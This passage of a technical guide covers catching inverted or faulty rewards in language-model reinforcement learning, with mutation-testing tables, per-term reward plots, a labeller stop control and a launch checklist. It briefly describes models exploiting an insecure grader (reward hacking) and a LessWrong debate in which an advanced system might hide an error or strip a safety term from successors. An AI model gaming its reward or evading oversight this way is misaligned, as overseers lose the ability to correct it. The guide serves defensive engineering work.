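| UltraFeedback's false top scores | No | Caught only by an end-to-end test | A response with the lowest rating would have left the scoring pipeline with one of the highest. |
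| Toxicity exercise | Partly, by changing which score the code reads | Caught only by an end-to-end test | With the real classifier, hateful text gets a positive reward where a test should require a negative one. |
| Open R1's grader | Yes, by changing a 0 to a 1 | Caught | The survivor points to a test with a wrong answer and a plain-number key, and the old grader gives that answer a 1. |
| Driving rewards that favour a crash | Partly, by changing a weight | Caught | A heavier collision penalty survives until someone compares a crash with a parked car, and seven of the nine rewards fail that test. |
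| Disputed Orca pairs | No | Missed | The code did what its authors intended, but they assumed that certain models always write the better answer. |
| TRL's KL correction | No | Missed | Most teams would have mutated their own call to the library and left the formula inside it alone. |
| DeepSpeed and loss-averaging bugs | No | Missed | These faults were outside the reward code, and the models still learned. |
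| GPT-4o's user feedback | Partly, by changing a weight | Missed | The new signal weakened the main one without necessarily reversing the order of any pair. |
| Goblins | No | Missed | Nobody would have thought to write a test about goblins. |

The ten cases are too few and too different to give a success rate. Some verdicts also depend on who does the testing. UltraFeedback's developers could have caught the false scores, but the teams that downloaded the dataset could not have caught them by testing their own code, because that code passed on the wrong numbers correctly. TRL's developers could have caught the KL bug with a four-token example worked out from the published formula. The Open R1 verdict is less certain than it looks, because a code comment shows that somebody chose the 1 on purpose, and the same person might have written a test that required it.

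In the toxicity exercise, the most obvious test, which requires clean text to score higher than hateful text, would have passed. An engineer might add this test after planting a mutant that negates the reward for hateful text and seeing it survive. The table uses the scores from the course forum.

| Version | Clean text | Hateful text | Clean beats hateful | Hateful is below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
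| Code as written | 3.1 | 2.8 | Passes | Fails |
| Mutant | 3.1 | −2.8 | Passes | Passes |
| Correct code | 3.1 | −3.2 | Passes | Passes |

The mutant also survives the new test, and it is closer to the correct code than the original is. An engineer who stops after adding one plausible test would miss the bug, but rerunning the mutant and looking at the two scores for hateful text would reveal it.

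### Refactors and merged code

The GPT-2 verdict depends on timing. Before the refactor the signs were right, so mutation testing would have found no bug, only a missing test. That test would then have had to fail after the refactor, which it can do only if it runs the code that training uses. Here is an invented refactor that leaves the test behind:

```
def total_reward(score, kl):             # the tests still call this
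    return score - BETA * kl

def training_step(score, kl):            # training now uses this
    objective = -score - BETA * kl
    update_policy(objective)
```

The tests pass because `total_reward` is still correct, but only the tests call it now. Deleting the old function would expose the outdated tests by making them crash. Rerunning the sign mutants on the new code would also expose them. If the tests used to catch a negated reward and now pass despite it, they no longer run the code in use.

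Merging two correct branches can create the same fault. Suppose one programmer changes `kl_penalty` to return a negative number and updates its only caller to add the result, while a colleague writes a second trainer that follows the old convention and subtracts the result. Both branches pass their own tests, and version control reports no conflict because the programmers edited different lines. In the merged code, the second trainer rewards drift from the reference model. A team therefore needs to run the direction and KL tests on the merged code, through the script that will start the real run.

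Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide based on training the SmolLM3 language model, advises testing every change, including library upgrades and commits that "only changed two lines". A library upgrade can alter a sign convention without anyone touching the project's code, so it should trigger the same tests as a refactor.

### At launch and in the first steps

A well-tested project can still start training with the wrong settings file or an old copy of the reward model. The engineer can catch this by using the live reward to score a few pairs of outputs whose correct order is known, before the first update and at regular intervals afterwards. If the reward is fixed, these scores should stay the same, so any change means someone has altered the reward during the run. If the team keeps retraining the reward model, the scores can change, but the better output in each pair must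 still score higher.

This check covers the reward but not the update. If a sign flips between the reward function and the optimiser, the live reward still ranks every pair correctly while training moves the policy the wrong way. To catch this, the run can also log how much more likely the policy is to write the better response than the worse one. Averaged over the pairs, that difference should tend to rise. The trend will be noisy because the policy is training on other prompts.

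For a grader that checks code, the team can also run Zhang's check before training by scoring the untrained model's programs with a stricter set of tests. The check's results had a correlation of 0.80 with later wrong rewards, and 0.79 after controlling for exercise difficulty. Zhang stresses that the method predicts where wrong rewards will occur, not how much they will harm the model.

Someone should read samples from the first training steps alongside the untrained model's answers to the same prompts. In the GPT-2 run, one sample would have been enough, because the model soon wrote nothing but explicit text. If a fault has spoiled a fifth of the answers, 20 random samples have a 99% chance of including at least one bad answer. If it has spoiled 3%, the share of UltraFeedback's records with false top scores, the chance is only 46%. Sorting by score, as Argilla did, finds such records sooner.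 During training, the reader can take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt, hide the scores and decide which answer is better. Repeated disagreement with the scores on easy cases suggests that the reward is inverted.

Someone who reads answers one at a time can miss that a policy has started to repeat itself. *Evaluation Blindness* describes this kind of collapse, in which every answer looks good but the variety is gone. The reader should therefore compare several answers to the same prompt.

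### A separate plot for each reward term

A plot of the total reward can hide a wrong sign on one term. Suppose a reward should add the share of correct answers and subtract 0.2 times the share with broken formatting. During training, the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 60%, and the share with broken formatting rises from 10% to 40%. With the right sign, the average reward goes from 0.48 to 0.52. With the wrong sign, it goes from 0.52 to 0.68. The total rises in both cases, so only a separate plot of the formatting errors shows the problem.

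TRL can draw such plots. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL logs the average and spread of each reward function as well as the weighted total. This helps only if the project puts each term in its own function. If one function calculates correctness, formatting and length together, the log contains only their sum.

TRL also logs the share of samples from groups in which every answer got the same reward. A grader that always returns 1 pushes this share to 100%. Inverting a grader doesn't change the share, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves the spread within each group the same.

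The KL plot needs some care. TRL's GRPO code leaves the KL penalty out by default, and logs the KL only when the penalty is on. For each token it estimates the KL as

x − log x − 1

where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This can never be negative. The earlier example, a word with a probability of 0.2 under the reference and 0.02 under the policy, gives 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, where the simpler estimate gave −2.3. A clearly negative value on this plot therefore means a bug in the code, while with the simpler estimate it could also come from the generator's settings.

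von Csefalvay, in *The post-training instrument cluster*, warns that the GRPO loss can rise, fall or oscillate in a healthy run. He adds that the average reward means nothing by itself, because GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group. That is too strong for a term with a plain meaning. If the share of badly formatted answers quadruples, something is wrong, whatever the normalisation does.

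Another useful plot compares the training grader with a stricter one that doesn't affect training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* plots the gap between a secure and an insecure grader to measure how much a model exploits the insecure one. (In those experiments, models learned to exploit it very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.) If the training grader were inverted, its reward would rise while the stricter grader's fell.

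None of these plots would have shown the goblins to someone who wasn't looking for them. Once OpenAI suspected particular words, it compared how each reward signal scored answers to the same task with and without them. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. A team can run the same comparison during training for traits it already worries about, such as flattery or length. OpenAI found the cause only after it had begun training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit too.

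### A stop control that any labeller can use

After the faulty GPT-2 run, OpenAI proposed an Andon cord, which would have let the people who were awake and reading the output stop the training. In OpenAI's runs with continuous labelling, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the text. If the faulty run worked this way, a labeller could have stopped it soon after the explicit text appeared.

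The control should pause the run and save its state, so that a false alarm wastes little compute. On 200 GPUs, a half-hour pause wastes 100 GPU hours, while eight hours of overnight training towards the wrong goal wastes 1,600. Labellers could raise 15 false alarms and still waste less compute than those eight hours would. They need a simple rule, such as pausing the run when most of the answers in a batch deserve the lowest rating. They also need to know that nobody will blame them for a false alarm, and someone has to be on call to look at the samples.

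The program can do part of this automatically. If human ratings fall while the logged reward climbs, the policy is learning something that people dislike, and the program can pause the run and alert an engineer. In a run that uses only a grader and has no labellers, the stricter grader can trigger the pause, and anyone who reads the samples should also be able to pause the run.

### Would people notice in a far more capable system?

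The GPT-2 bug also set off a debate about artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of thinking. In 2020 Anirandis, a contributor to the AI safety forum LessWrong, asked whether a similar bug in such a system could be catastrophic. If the system's goal were an accurate description of human values, one flipped sign could make it pursue what people most want to avoid, which might be worse than extinction.

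Several people replied that developers would notice in time. One put the odds below one in a million that a system trained from scratch on a negated objective would kill everyone before developers noticed, because it would most likely fail to learn at all. Anirandis also cites the researcher Rohin Shah's view that such an error could plausibly get through training only if the system were already clever enough to think of hiding it.

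Anirandis came to agree that developers would probably notice an inverted objective before release, and began to worry about later changes instead. In an example from another contributor, Gwern, a programmer reverses the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database without updating every program that reads it, and a system that is still learning starts to make its own target worse. Anirandis suggested that safety checks would catch such a mistake, but a sceptic replied that checks, careful developers and automated tests all fail sometimes.

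The odds in this debate are guesses. Language models learn from ordinary text before anyone applies a reward, so the argument that an inverted system would learn nothing fits them poorly. GPT-2 could already write when its reward flipped, so it wrote fluent text of the wrong kind. The argument that people would notice is stronger, but it holds only if somebody is watching and can stop the run.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) had already suggested designing systems so that no simple error leads to an outcome worse than death. He considers and rejects a patch that adds a decoy W to the human values V. W gives an enormous penalty to something harmless and otherwise pointless, such as a piece of paper with a certain code on it. The table uses invented numbers to show what each sign error would favour.

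| Outcome | V + W, as intended | −(V + W), everything flipped | −V + W, only V flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | **10** | −10 | −10 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse than death | −100 | 100 | **100** |
| Everyone dies and coded paper fills the world | −1,000 | **1,000** | −1,000 |

If the sign of the whole sum flips, the system fills the world with paper, which is no worse than extinction. Anirandis points out that the decoy W fails if only V flips. Yudkowsky himself objects that the system might remove W from any successor it builds, because the paper would be a danger only while W was part of the goal.

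He prefers to leave the worst outcomes out of the goal. If people label death and everything worse simply as "bad", a reward with a flipped sign can't favor the worst of these outcomes over the others. The GPT-2 instructions, by contrast, told labellers to give explicit text very low ratings, so the flipped reward specifically favored that text. But a reward without such ratings would also discourage explicit text less when its sign is right.

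### A launch checklist

Before launch:

1. Run the reward tests on the unchanged code and explain every failure before making any mutants.
2. Plant sign, scale and field-name faults everywhere between the raw data and the optimiser, including the settings files. For each survivor, add a test or record why the change is harmless.
3. Send known-answer records through the whole preference pipeline, with some from every source and language.
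4. Give every grader a right answer, a wrong answer and an empty one. Run some of the untrained model's answers through a stricter grader as well.
5. Run the direction and KL tests on the merged code, with the launch script and the final settings.
6. Before an expensive run, train small models on the reward, its negation and random numbers, and compare them on an independent measure.

At launch:

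7. Record the code version, settings and library versions. If any of them changes, repeat step 5.
8. Score the known-answer pairs with the live reward.
9. Decide who will read samples and who will answer an alarm, including at night.

During the run:

10. Read samples from the first steps, then the highest- and lowest-scoring answers at regular intervals.
11. Plot every reward term separately, alongside a measure that doesn't use the training reward.
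12. Let anyone who reads the output pause the run.

### The cost beside one wasted run

Running the mutants takes only about 26 minutes on one processor, by the earlier estimate. Step 6 takes more compute. An example run from Hugging Face trains a model with half a billion parameters on eight GPUs for about a day, or 192 GPU hours. Nine runs of a tenth of that length, three for each version of the reward, would take about 173 GPU hours. Most of the expense is people's time. If the checklist takes an engineer three days, and each day costs as much as 500 GPU hours, the total is equivalent to about 1,670 GPU hours.

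The table shows how likely the checklist must be to save a run before it is worth using. The middle row is the compute Hugging Face spent restarting and debugging SmolLM3 after an unexpected problem with scaling up, which came to a sixth of the 276,480 GPU hours of the main training run. That problem had nothing to do with rewards, but it shows how much compute a setback can use.

| Computing time at stake | GPU hours | Chance of saving it needed to break even |
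|---|---|---|
| Small example run | 192 | Cannot break even |
| SmolLM3's restart and debugging | 46,080 | 3.6% |
| Olmo 3.1's reinforcement learning stage | About 134,000 | 1.2% |

Nobody has measured how likely these faults are, and a team that notices one early loses only part of a run. For the small run, it makes more sense to write a few ordering tests, start training and read the samples. For the large ones, the checklist takes less work with each launch, because the team can reuse the tests and the list of faults.
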